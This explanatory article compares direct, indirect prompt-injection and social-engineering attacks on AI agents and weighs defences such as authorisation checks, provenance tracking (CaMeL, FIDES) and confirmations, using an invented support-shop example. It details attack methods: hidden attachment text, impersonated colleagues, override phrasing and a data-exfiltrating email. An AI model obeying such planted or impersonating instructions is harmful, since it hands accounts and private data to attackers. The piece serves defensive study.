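# Direct, injection and social-engineering attacks on AI agents: how they differ and whether each needs its own defence

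## Three ways to attack an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email account, a browser, a payment service or a shell (a computer's command line). An agent acts on text, so anyone who can get the right text in front of it may be able to steer what it does. In a direct attack, a stranger types a request into the app. In an injection attack, a third party plants instructions in a web page, an email or a document that the agent will read later. In a social-engineering attack, a fraudster poses as someone whom the agent or its user trusts. Security researchers and developers disagree about the remedy. Some want a separate defence for each kind of attack, some want limits on what any agent can do once someone has misled it, and others favour training that makes the model harder to manipulate.

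### How text becomes an action

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a hybrid of a language model and ordinary software. The model only produces text. The software gathers the developer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved material and the results of earlier tool use into the context, which is all the text the model reads before its next step. The model then continues that text. Where a tool would help, it writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names the tool and fills in its fields (for an email, the recipient, subject and message). Software outside the model carries out the request, for example by sending the email or changing a record, and adds the result to the context. The model then takes another turn. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), also describes agents by this loop, in which a model's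 output drives an action and the result becomes new input.

Kim and colleagues distinguish retrieval tools, which collect information, for example by searching the web or opening a file, from execution tools, which change something, for example by writing a file or running a command. If an agent has both, outside text can lead it to take actions with real consequences, so a trick that makes a chatbot print something embarrassing may make an agent transfer money. No programmer wrote down the path from text to action in advance, because an agent can choose its next step based on whatever is in its context at that moment, whereas in traditional software the developer fixes most of the steps beforehand.

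### No boundary between instructions and data

The weakness behind many of these attacks became widely known in September 2022. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) discussed an example by Riley Goodside, who had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the directions above it and produce a joke phrase, and the model did. Willison proposed the name prompt injection, after SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form field. A poorly written program pastes the field into a larger command, and the database runs all of it.

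Databases can use parameterised queries to protect against SQL injection. The program sends the command and the user's data separately, and the database never runs the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for material to work on. In April 2023 he added a note to his post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

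Prompt injection is possible because a language model processes instructions and data through the same mechanism, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with a database, which has one mechanism for running instructions and another for storing data. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. If an applicant hides a line in the CV that orders the system to approve it, the model processes that line in the same way as the recruiter's own instructions.

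Developers use special markers, or role tags, to separate their instructions from the user's words and from tool output, and training is supposed to teach the model how much authority each part carries. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well these tags determine the role a model assigns to a passage. They trained small classifiers to read that role from the model's internal activity, using identical web text inside different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When they applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening, the style of a passage outweighed its tag. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with correct tags and 83% with no tags. With the whole conversation inside user tags, it still scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

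The classifiers also mostly identified text in a user's style as user text when it was inside tool tags. Injected commands often take this form. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles and 70% where they measured the most. This result is a correlation, and the method needs access to a model's internals, which outsiders have only for open models. Still, it fits David C's account, in which labels and training add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

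Even a perfect label would not always settle whether a passage is an attack, because that depends on the user's task and the sender's standing, and the words alone may not reveal either. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is material to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. They also describe an email requesting details of a company's stock-market listing, which could be routine from a colleague but an attack from somebody else.

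### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, an older term for a program that holds privileges and ends up using them for someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident behind the term. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let users run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operating system also let the compiler write to files in its own home directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the billing records were in that directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

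The check and the program had both worked as designed. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence for its home directory, but it could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would then give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and he could give only a capability he already had.

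David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because, he argues, they cannot be repaired as a classical confused deputy can. An agent may hold both the developer's and the user's permissions while its context contains text from other people. The same prediction process that produces the rest of its output also determines which permission it uses, and for whom.

### Telling the attacks apart

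The kinds of attack differ in who the attacker is, which channel the attack uses, whom it harms, and what about it is false or unauthorised.

In a direct attack, the attacker uses the app's ordinary interface, as any user would. Goodside's translation trick was a direct attack, and so are most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. NIST uses the term direct prompt injection only when the user's instructions compete with higher-trust ones from the developer, but a direct attack can also be a plain request for something the user has no right to. When models only produced text, attackers usually wanted a forbidden answer or a copy of the developer's instructions. If the model has tools, NIST notes, an attacker may manipulate tool use and perhaps compromise the systems behind the app, so the attack can harm the operator or another customer.

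In an injection attack, which researchers also call indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions into content that the agent processes. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant and on test applications built with GPT-4. The attacker can place instructions on a web page that a search will find, in code that a programming assistant will read, or in an email to someone whose assistant handles the inbox, all without opening the victim's app. One poisoned page can reach every user whose app retrieves it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a reversal from 2022 to 2023, in which the app's user went from being the attacker to being the victim.

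It is less clear how much the route affects the attacker's chances. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested two routes for giving malicious instructions to five models as they drafted industrial documents such as safety data sheets. Over 3,000 trials, instructions at the end of the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time, and instructions hidden in the source document succeeded 57.0% of the time. The gap between models was far larger, with average success rates from about 11% to about 90%. The models were only writing documents and could not act on a bank account or inbox, so the percentages do not apply directly to agents.

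A social-engineering attack gives the user or the agent a false belief about who is asking or what they are approving. When the target is the user, the attacker deceives them into requesting something harmful or approving it when the agent asks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, the company often designs agents to seek confirmation before important actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase. A deceived user can give that confirmation in good faith.

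In the other branch, the attacker uses impersonation to give the agent a false belief. "Belief" here means that the context contains a false statement about who someone is or what someone has checked, and the model's next step treats the statement as true. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests this branch in a simulated environment. The attacker has partial knowledge about the user and can only converse with the agent, over several turns and through message channels outside the user's device. It cannot change the developer's instructions or plant text in tool results. The attack succeeds if the agent's own tool calls cause a financial loss or leak sensitive information. In these scripts, the attacker impersonates someone trustworthy and starts with a small request, such as $50 for parking, before working up to something like a $3,000 deposit for surgery. The conversation need not contain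 anything that looks like an order to ignore previous instructions.

| Kind of attack | Attacker | Channel | Whom it harms | What is false or unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Someone in the user's position | The app's ordinary interface | The operator, another customer or an outsider | The asker has no right to the action |
| Injection | A third party outside the session | Pages, emails, files or tool results that the agent reads | Usually the user or the user's organisation | The instruction comes from someone with no authority over the agent |
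| Social engineering of the user | A fraudster in contact with the user | A call, message or web page, then the user's own session | Usually the user | The user's belief about the request or the approval |
| Social engineering of the agent | Someone posing as a trusted party | Messages that reach the agent | The user, or whoever owns the account or the money | The sender's identity or claim |

### One recovery address, several attacks

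Suppose a web shop runs a support agent that can look up accounts, read tickets and their attachments, and change an account's recovery email, the address to which the shop sends password-reset links. Whoever controls that address can take over the account. The agent's permission covers every account, and the shop has no authorisation check, meaning that no software outside the model checks whether the person making a request is allowed to have that action done. The shop is invented, but attackers have taken over real accounts through Meta's support assistant. All three attacks end in the same tool call, which replaces the recovery email of a customer, Mara, with an address the attacker controls.

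In the direct attack, a stranger opens the support chat, gives Mara's username and asks for a new recovery address, saying the old mailbox has stopped working. The message enters the context as the user's words, alongside the developer's instructions. The agent makes the change without a jailbreak, because changing recovery addresses is its job. Brodt and colleagues distinguish getting text into the context from getting past a model's refusals, and they note that the first may be enough when the model would ordinarily perform the action. The log would contain a polite request and the matching tool call, so an investigator would have to notice that nothing ties the person in the chat to Mara's account.

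In the injection attack, the attacker files a ticket about a late parcel and attaches a document. The document contains an instruction to the agent, written in the same colour as the background, to change the address on Mara's account. Later, an employee asks the agent to summarise the open tickets. The agent calls the tool that reads attachments, which adds the whole document to its context, including the invisible line. The agent then changes the address with its next tool call, and may well go on to write a good summary.

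This time the log would show an employee authorised to use the agent, a request for a summary, and a change to an account that the request didn't mention. The mismatch would be visible, but its cause would be visible only if the log kept the text that the tool returned. If the log listed only tool calls, investigators could trace the change no further than the employee. David C suggests that operators consider logging the model's full input and output as well.

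An attacker who deceives the agent by impersonation doesn't need hidden text. Suppose the agent also accepts messages from staff. Posing as a colleague in the fraud team, the attacker writes that Mara has phoned and passed the identity check, and asks the agent to enter her new address. The agent treats this as an ordinary work message and makes the same tool call. The log shows a request with a reason and an action that matches it. A real colleague who had checked Mara's identity could have written the same message, so someone would have to ask the colleague or find a reliable record of where the message came from to tell the difference.

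In the remaining version, the attacker speaks only to Mara. He phones her, claiming to be from the shop's security department, tells her that someone is trying to break into her account, and persuades her to move it to a "protected" address. She logs in and asks the agent for the change. The agent shows her the new address and asks her to confirm it, which she does. The context contains no false identity, because Mara is the authorised user, the person on whose behalf the agent is entitled to act. The log would show a logged-in customer, a clear request, a confirmation and the matching tool call, but the shop has no record of the phone call in which the attacker lied to her. A basic authorisation check would also have let the change through.

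### Where the kinds overlap

One attack can easily fall into two of these categories, because "direct" and "injection" describe how an attack arrives, while "social engineering" describes how it persuades. For example, a stranger who falsely types "this is my account" into a support chat is attacking directly, because the words come through the ordinary interface, and is also using social engineering, by impersonating the account's owner.

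Injections often rely on persuasion. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a study of a large public competition, lists posing as an administrator, a developer or the user among the attack strategies. The attacks in *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) put social cues into web pages, such as a claim that 90% of users have already completed a step. OpenAI classes prompt injection in general as a type of social engineering. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it says that, in its experience, the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple overrides.

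Some attacks fit all three labels. Greshake and colleagues describe a web page that adds a malicious prompt to whatever a visitor copies from it, which the visitor then pastes into ChatGPT. A third party wrote the instruction, a person was tricked into delivering it, and it arrived in the user's own message. Other attacks fit none of the labels well. Kim and colleagues list planted data that contains no instruction, such as a false payment detail, which reaches the agent the way an injection does but works by deceiving it. Chang and colleagues include an insider who sends a malicious instruction from a genuine company account. The insider impersonates nobody, and the system's own policy may count the email as trusted.

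This makes figures for the different kinds of attack hard to compare, because one study may count as injection what another counts as social engineering. He and colleagues deal with the problem by running their tasks under two conditions. In the first, the attacker may only converse. In the second, the attacker also inserts explicit orders, such as telling the agent to ignore its safety rules and make the transfer at once. The attacker uses the same message channels and wants the same money or data in both, so the conditions differ only in the added orders.

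## The case for a separate defence against each kind of attack

The attacks on Mara's account exploited different gaps. Nothing linked the chat to the account, nothing recorded that the new address came from a stranger's attachment, nothing verified the supposed colleague, and no warning made Mara understand what she was approving.

The case for separate defences is that authorisation, provenance and identity are different properties of a request, so a test of one gives no information about the others. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a proposal for combining agent controls, similarly describes existing defences as "not interchangeable". For example, software that tracks where data came from may not cover every dangerous tool, and a permission to send email may not restrict who receives it.

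### Authorisation against direct attacks

A filter for suspicious wording would not have stopped the stranger in the support chat, because Mara could have sent the same message. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) concludes from Hardy's compiler that the content of an action does not reveal whether the person behind it is authorised.

The remedy is an authorisation check in software outside the model. When a customer logs in, the shop's server ties the chat session to that customer's account. If the model then writes a tool call that would change a recovery address, the software compares the account in the call with the session's account and rejects the call if they differ. The check doesn't use anything said in the conversation, so a more convincing story doesn't help the attacker.

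The check has to be outside the model because an attacker may control what the model writes. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) assumes the attacker fully controls the model's output and examines whether the identity and permission layer still limits the damage. It requires that every permission trace back to a grant by a human, that permissions only narrow as one agent hands work to another, and that a stolen credential be useless to any program other than the one it was issued to.

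Checks that rely on a model's judgement are weaker. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites a test of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In deliberately ambiguous scenarios, the system missed 81.0% of the actions it should have caught. Of the actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the system's classifier, because the agent carried them out by editing files.

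An authorisation check therefore has to cover every route to the data. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) calls for strict authentication and authorisation whenever a model interacts with external resources, which includes reading them. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that an agent's document search can return files the user has no right to see if the operator has not connected the search to its access controls.

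This defence is hard to apply to account recovery. Many people who want a new recovery address have lost access to the old mailbox and perhaps the password too, so they can't log in. The shop then has to verify their identity another way, and an impostor can try to exploit that method.

### Provenance against injection attacks

An authorisation check would have allowed the address change hidden in the ticket attachment, because the employee who asked for the summary had permission to change addresses. The check would not have tested where the instruction came from. A provenance defence records that origin and prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions.

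CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a leading example. It divides the work between two models, an idea Willison had proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works and give a small example, in which the agent must find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a note about a meeting:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. The program fetches the channel's messages, has another model find Bob's address in them, and sends the note to that address.
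2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the messages. The planning model doesn't read them.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an email address. The interpreter stores the address with tags recording where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before the note goes out, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short function that examines the tool, the values and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny".

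Under a policy that requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter would refuse to send the note, because an attacker might have written the message containing the address.

The plan exists before any untrusted text arrives, so a hidden instruction cannot add a step to it. In Mara's case, the plan for summarising tickets would have contained no call that changes an address, so the invisible line in the attachment could at worst have spoiled the summary. If the employee had asked the agent to make whatever changes the tickets requested, the plan would have contained that call, and the tag on the new address would have been the only protection.

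In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tasks and plants injections in the data. In 97 of them, the attacker needed a tool call or file access that the plan would never contain. In the other 47, the defence depended on the tags and policies.

Those policies reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed. Garby and colleagues ran it on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, without attacks. Turning on the policy checks cut the share of runs it completed from 66.7% to 37.5% with one model and from 70.8% to 37.5% with another. The sample is small, and the margin of error on the 37.5% figure is about 27 percentage points either way.

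CaMeL resisted every attack in the finished runs with its checks on, and attackers succeeded in only 5 of 622 finished runs with the checks off, so most of the protection came from fixing the plan in advance. These results may understate the value of the checks, because AgentDojo dates from 2024, before CaMeL, so its attacks don't target CaMeL's design. An attacker who knew how CaMeL works would target tasks whose plans already contain the call they need.

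Strict policies block legitimate tasks that resemble attacks. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill using the details in a file, the payment has to depend on untrusted text, so a strict policy refuses it. Garby and colleagues report a similar drop in completed tasks for TypeGuard, another system that enforces rules on the flow of data. On AgentDojo's tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service, it completed 15 of 21 without policies and 8 with them.

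*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design meant to recover some of this loss. Each piece of data gets one label for whether it is trustworthy and another for who may read it. In an ordinary agent with such labels, one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted and blocks any consequential action afterwards. FIDES puts the email's text in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading the text.

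Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on what an email says. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar entry if any of three emails contains a meeting request. FIDES can have an isolated model answer only yes or no, which gives an attacker almost no way to pass an instruction to the planning model. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the meeting's details into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool.

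In tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without policy checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with them. Without any attacks, the agents completed these shares of AgentDojo's tasks:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
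| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did better than an ordinary agent under the same policies on every group of tasks except travel, where they let many tools run on untrusted data and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks. FIDES should therefore complete more tasks as models improve, but the refusals caused by the policies will remain.

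Benchmarks may also understate the drawbacks of these defences. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmark tasks are fully specified in the user's prompt, which favours defences that block everything else. Real agents often have to follow a configuration file or act on what they find. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on such tasks, and none was secure, useful and fast at once. Running an agent with some of the defences that control execution cost up to three times as much as running one undefended.

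Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planning model can allow a particular piece of untrusted data to be used in a sensitive action, provided it does so before reading anything untrusted. The agent completed between 65% and 75% of the banking runs, depending on the model, and resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as the file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Provenance tracking cannot distinguish a good payment request from a bad one when the user has told the agent to follow whatever instructions are in the file.

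The tracking can also miss leaks. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter changes a value's label only when a line that alters the value runs. An attacker could therefore have a program set a marker to "rich", change it to "not rich" only if the bank balance is low, and send an email if the marker is still "rich". If the balance is high, the line that changes the marker never runs, so the marker's label stays public and the email reveals that the balance is high. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, inherits this limitation. Its design also lets untrusted data affect which branch of a plan runs, though the attacker still cannot write a new branch.

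### Identity checks and clear confirmations against social engineering

To stop the fake colleague, the shop could require staff to send requests from a logged-in account and have software attach the verified name to each message, so that a typed signature would no longer count as proof of identity. For sensitive changes, the shop could add an out-of-band check, which confirms a claim through a different channel from the one it arrived on. An employee could call the colleague on a number from the staff directory, or the shop could write to Mara's existing mailbox and wait for her reply.

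Verifying Mara's identity doesn't help when the fraudster has deceived Mara herself. She needs to know what her approval will do. The agent showed her the new email address, but an address looks harmless to someone who believes it is "protected". A better confirmation message would warn her that whoever controls this mailbox can reset her password and take over her account, and that the shop's staff never ask customers to change their email address by phone. Software should build this message from the tool call, because an agent's own summary could leave out the warning.

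The approval must also apply to the action Mara saw. *CONTINUITY* describes CXI, a mechanism that ties permission to the exact effect of a tool call at the moment of execution. With such a mechanism, the agent could not show Mara one address and then enter another, but she could still approve the wrong address if a caller lied to her.

Identity is harder to establish with agents than with older software. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists identity management as an open problem. Standard login protocols such as OAuth are designed for applications that behave predictably and act for a single verified person or machine. An agent is less predictable, and its next step may depend on text from several people.

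Confirmations also burden users, who have to read them. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent prompts cause fatigue and leave users open to social engineering, and the Frontier Model Forum says that oversight may be only an illusion if users click through without reading. Provenance defences could make this worse. According to Garby and colleagues, the developers of TypeGuard suggest asking the user to confirm data flows that its policies would otherwise block. How well each question protects against injection depends on how carefully the user reads it, and a fraudster on the phone can tell the user what to answer.

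### What each defence misses

Applied to the shop, the three defences would work as follows:

| Defence | Direct attack | Injection attack | Social-engineering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation check tied to a verified account | Stops it: the stranger's session doesn't match Mara's account | Misses it: the employee has permission to change addresses | Misses a deceived Mara, who is logged in to her own account |
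| Provenance tracking | Misses it: the stranger's words count as the user's | Stops it: the attachment cannot add a step or supply the address | Misses a deceived Mara, whose request counts as trusted |
| Identity checks and clear confirmations | Mostly misses it: the stranger approves his own request | Catches it only if the employee notices something odd | Stops it if the shop reaches the right person and she understands the warning |

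An authorisation check stops the stranger because his session belongs to a different account or to none. It doesn't stop the injection attack, because the software checks the employee's permissions and he is allowed to change Mara's address. It would stop that attack only if the shop had reduced the agent's permissions while it wrote the summary, which is the kind of limit on the agent that the next section covers. Mara passes the check because she owns the account, and a rule that blocked her would block every customer. The check stops the fake colleague only if staff messages carry a verified account, because the software can't rely on a name that is just text in a message.

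**Provenance tracking.** This defence stops the injection because the hidden line can neither extend the plan nor supply a trusted address. It doesn't stop the direct attack, in which the user is the attacker, because CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's message as trustworthy. Wang and colleagues observe that researchers generally do the same. The shop could label customers' messages as untrusted, but the agent could then do nothing sensitive for an honest customer either.

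In the phone fraud, Mara herself types the new address the fraudster dictated, and no software could tag the phone call. With the fake colleague's message, the attack succeeds if the shop trusts everything in the staff channel, but trusting nothing there would block real colleagues' requests. Costa and colleagues allow for labels that list everyone who could have written a piece of data, and they note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. Provenance tracking can therefore help against impersonation once some other system has verified the sender.

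*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that FIDES targets indirect injection, and it proposes a broader check on outgoing data. The paper's software keeps a list of who may receive each private record and inspects every call that would send data out. The check still runs when someone has persuaded the agent that a disclosure is routine work. It could stop a fake colleague from obtaining Mara's records, but it isn't designed to judge whether her recovery address should change.

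An identity check or confirmation that helps against a direct attack may not help against an injection. In the direct attack, the confirmation appears in the chat, where the attacker clicks "yes". A message to Mara's existing mailbox would reach her and could stop the change. But the shop could hardly send one for every question about an order, so a stranger who only wanted to read her purchase history would probably get through. In the injection attack, the employee is genuine, so an identity check would find nothing wrong. A request to approve Mara's new address would look strange to an employee who had asked for a summary, but normal to one working through forty address changes.

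The defence against social engineering depends on who receives the question and whether that person understands it. Even in principle, it is the least certain of the three defences to work against the attack it is matched with. Evidence on how often identity checks fail comes later.

### The value of closing one route

A calculation with invented numbers shows why advocates want all three defences. Suppose an attacker tries each route once, with a 20% chance of success each time, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others. The chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 48.8%.

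If the shop installs an injection defence that cuts that route's success rate to 1%, the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − (0.99 × 0.8 × 0.8), or 36.6%. Even a perfect injection defence would leave it at 36%. Three weaker defences that each cut one route to 5% would protect the shop better, lowering the chance to 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), or 14.3%.

Attackers also choose which route to use. After the shop has cut injection's success rate to 1%, the attacker could make all three attempts by the direct route, which still succeeds 20% of the time, and the chance that at least one works would return to 48.8%.

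The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If one weakness in the model decided the outcome on every route, the three attempts would succeed or fail together. The attacker's overall chance would then be only 20%, and closing one route wouldn't reduce it. The calculation also doesn't show that the routes need different defences, because a single measure that reduced all of them to 5% would give the same 14.3%. The case for separate defences also depends on the table, especially the claim that no single check covers all three columns.

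### How published threat models divide the attacks

Recent surveys classify attackers in broadly similar ways but use conflicting terms. Kim and colleagues sort attackers by access. External attackers can only plant material for the agent to find, user-level attackers can put text into its input, and internal attackers can alter its components. They list six attack routes: indirect prompt injection, false data, poisoned tools, direct prompt injection, a poisoned model and poisoned memory. Dehghantanha sorts attackers into five classes and uses "external attacker" for someone who types into the agent like an ordinary user. Kim and colleagues would call that person a user-level attacker.

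Wang and colleagues divide prompt injection into direct, indirect and supply-chain attacks. Supply-chain attacks plant material in training data or in the document collections an agent consults. The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes direct from indirect injection, and lists memory poisoning and compromised tools alongside them. Both classifications therefore support distinguishing the person at the keyboard from someone who plants a document.

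None of them has a separate class for fraud against the agent's user or for impersonation of someone the agent trusts. Dehghantanha comes close with the compromised service, where an attacker takes over an email account and sends the agent instructions through what appears to be a legitimate channel.

These surveys classify attacks without prescribing a defence for each class, so a reader could accept all their distinctions and still prefer one shared defence. Wang and colleagues group defences by whether they work on the text, the model or the execution of actions. The Frontier Model Forum covers the model, the surrounding system and the tools as separate layers, while Dehghantanha recommends several overlapping layers because no single safeguard is reliable. Kim and colleagues argue that defences for individual components cannot secure an agent alone.

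Willison (2024) argued for a sharper distinction in a post headed "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", objecting to people using one term for the other. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, in which prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt, whereas jailbreaking tries to defeat the safety filters built into the model. He argues that an attack is not prompt injection if nobody has joined trusted and untrusted text.

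Willison's distinction differs from the one between direct and injection attacks. Goodside's translation trick was a direct attack, but it is also prompt injection under Willison's definition, because the application added the text to its own instructions. The stranger who asks for Mara's address to be changed fits neither of Willison's categories well, because he doesn't override any instruction or defeat a safety filter.

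Industry lists often group together attacks that Willison separates. *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, an article by the security vendor Pillar Security, says that two widely used catalogues, OWASP's top ten and MITRE ATLAS, treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The article accepts that this makes the lists simpler, but warns that a buyer who sees "prompt injection protection" on a product page may not know which attacks the product covers.

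The clearest arguments for separate controls come from work on permissions. *Delegation Without Trust* says that injection defences and authorisation controls are complementary and that neither subsumes the other. Injection defences remove or contain the malicious text, while authorisation controls limit what a subverted agent can do. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* criticises injection research for assuming that ordinary access control will handle everything else. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* faults several benchmarks for counting any injected instruction as an attack, even if the same action would have been authorised had it come from a legitimate source.

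These arguments concern the difference between injection and authorisation. Extending them to social engineering requires a further argument, based on cases like Mara's, where the instruction comes from the right person with the right permissions but is still the result of fraud.

### Attacks that mix the kinds

One objection is that real attackers combine these methods. A document can contain hidden instructions written to look like a note from the fraud team, so a shop that had to classify each attack before choosing a defence would often get it wrong.

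Advocates of separate defences can answer that the shop doesn't need to sort attacks by kind, because it runs all three checks on each sensitive tool call and each tests a different property. The interpreter tags the hidden note's contents as text from a customer's attachment even if the note claims to come from the fraud team. Some combinations of attacks make the attacker's task harder, since a stranger who also plants a document has to get past both the authorisation check and the provenance check.

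This answer is weaker when a mixed attack moves text to a place where it looks legitimate. In an example from Greshake and colleagues, a user unknowingly copies a prompt from a malicious web page and pastes it into an agent. A provenance system would label the prompt as trusted, and an authorisation check would pass because the user is logged in and has every right to act. The only remaining safeguard would be a clear confirmation step.

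Separate checks also depend on information from one another. *CONTINUITY* gives the example of a compromised component that discards the record of where data came from. Another part of the system then issues a valid approval for the exact action, even though the policy no longer has the facts it needed. For the checks to work together, the message's label has to include the verified sender's name and stay attached to the message until the tool call.

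Even well-connected checks find nothing wrong with the insider Chang and colleagues describe, because his company account is genuine and he may have permission for the action he requests.

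## The case for limiting what a deceived agent can do

People who favour limiting the agent start from hard cases like this insider's. They assume that some attacks will fool the agent whatever the shop does, and they ask how much damage it could then do. On this view, the kind of attack matters less than which tools the agent can use. If the support agent cannot change Mara's recovery address while it summarises tickets, an instruction to change it will fail whether it comes from an attachment or from someone posing as a colleague.

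### A persuasive email that filters miss

In its March 2026 post on prompt injection, OpenAI argued for limiting what a deceived agent can do. Early injections could be as simple as instructions to AI agents written into a Wikipedia article, and models often followed them. OpenAI says that newer models are less likely to do so, and that attackers have responded by using elements of social engineering.

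Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025 as an attack on ChatGPT. The email reads like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring, and asks the recipient to finalise some job descriptions, check budgets with the finance team, and find an employee's name and address in the inbox. Further down, it claims that the recipient's AI assistant has full authorisation to submit those details to a "compliance validation system" at a public address. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new-employee process.

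That figure covers one email and one request, and the request included an instruction to follow up every source, which helped the attacker. OpenAI doesn't report how many tests it ran, and it says that most of the data-stealing attacks it knows of fail because the model's safety training leads the agent to refuse. The 50% figure is therefore good evidence that a plausible email can work, but a poor guide to how often injections succeed in general.

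A common defence is what OpenAI calls "AI firewalling", in which a program between the agent and the outside world classifies incoming text as malicious or ordinary. OpenAI says these filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks. The filter would have to detect a lie, often without the facts that expose it. The example email looks like routine office email to anyone who doesn't know whether the company has such a compliance system or ever authorised the assistant to use it.

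OpenAI gives no figures for this claim, but Willison (2025) reports some in the blog series *Prompt injection*. They come from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, tested 12 published defences. Four of the defences were filters. Fixed attacks got past them 0% to 26% of the time, depending on the filter, while automated attackers that could retry and adjust their wording succeeded 71% to 94% of the time.

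### The support worker as a model

OpenAI bases its alternative on how companies manage staff. A support worker who can give refunds deals with customers who have a reason to lie. One may claim that an earlier refund never arrived, and another may threaten harm unless he gets one. The company gives its workers rules but expects some manipulation to succeed, so its software limits how much any customer can receive and flags emails that look like phishing. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a human would have in the agent's position and build those. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost.

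OpenAI decides where to put controls using source-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the email example, the source is the inbox, which anyone who knows the address can write to, and the sink is the agent's ability to send data to an outside address. The attack needs both, so a developer can trace each path from a source to a sink and put a control on it. The sink is often the better place for the control, because the software can check a specific action there, such as sending particular data to a particular address, without judging whether an email is honest.

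### How Safe Url works

Safe Url is OpenAI's control for one sink, the loading of web addresses. When a browser or an agent requests a page, it sends the full address to the website, which commonly records it. An attacker can therefore try to make an agent request an address on the attacker's site with private information added to the end, and then read that information in the site's records. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the user may notice nothing, because the agent can make the request in the background while loading an image or previewing a link.

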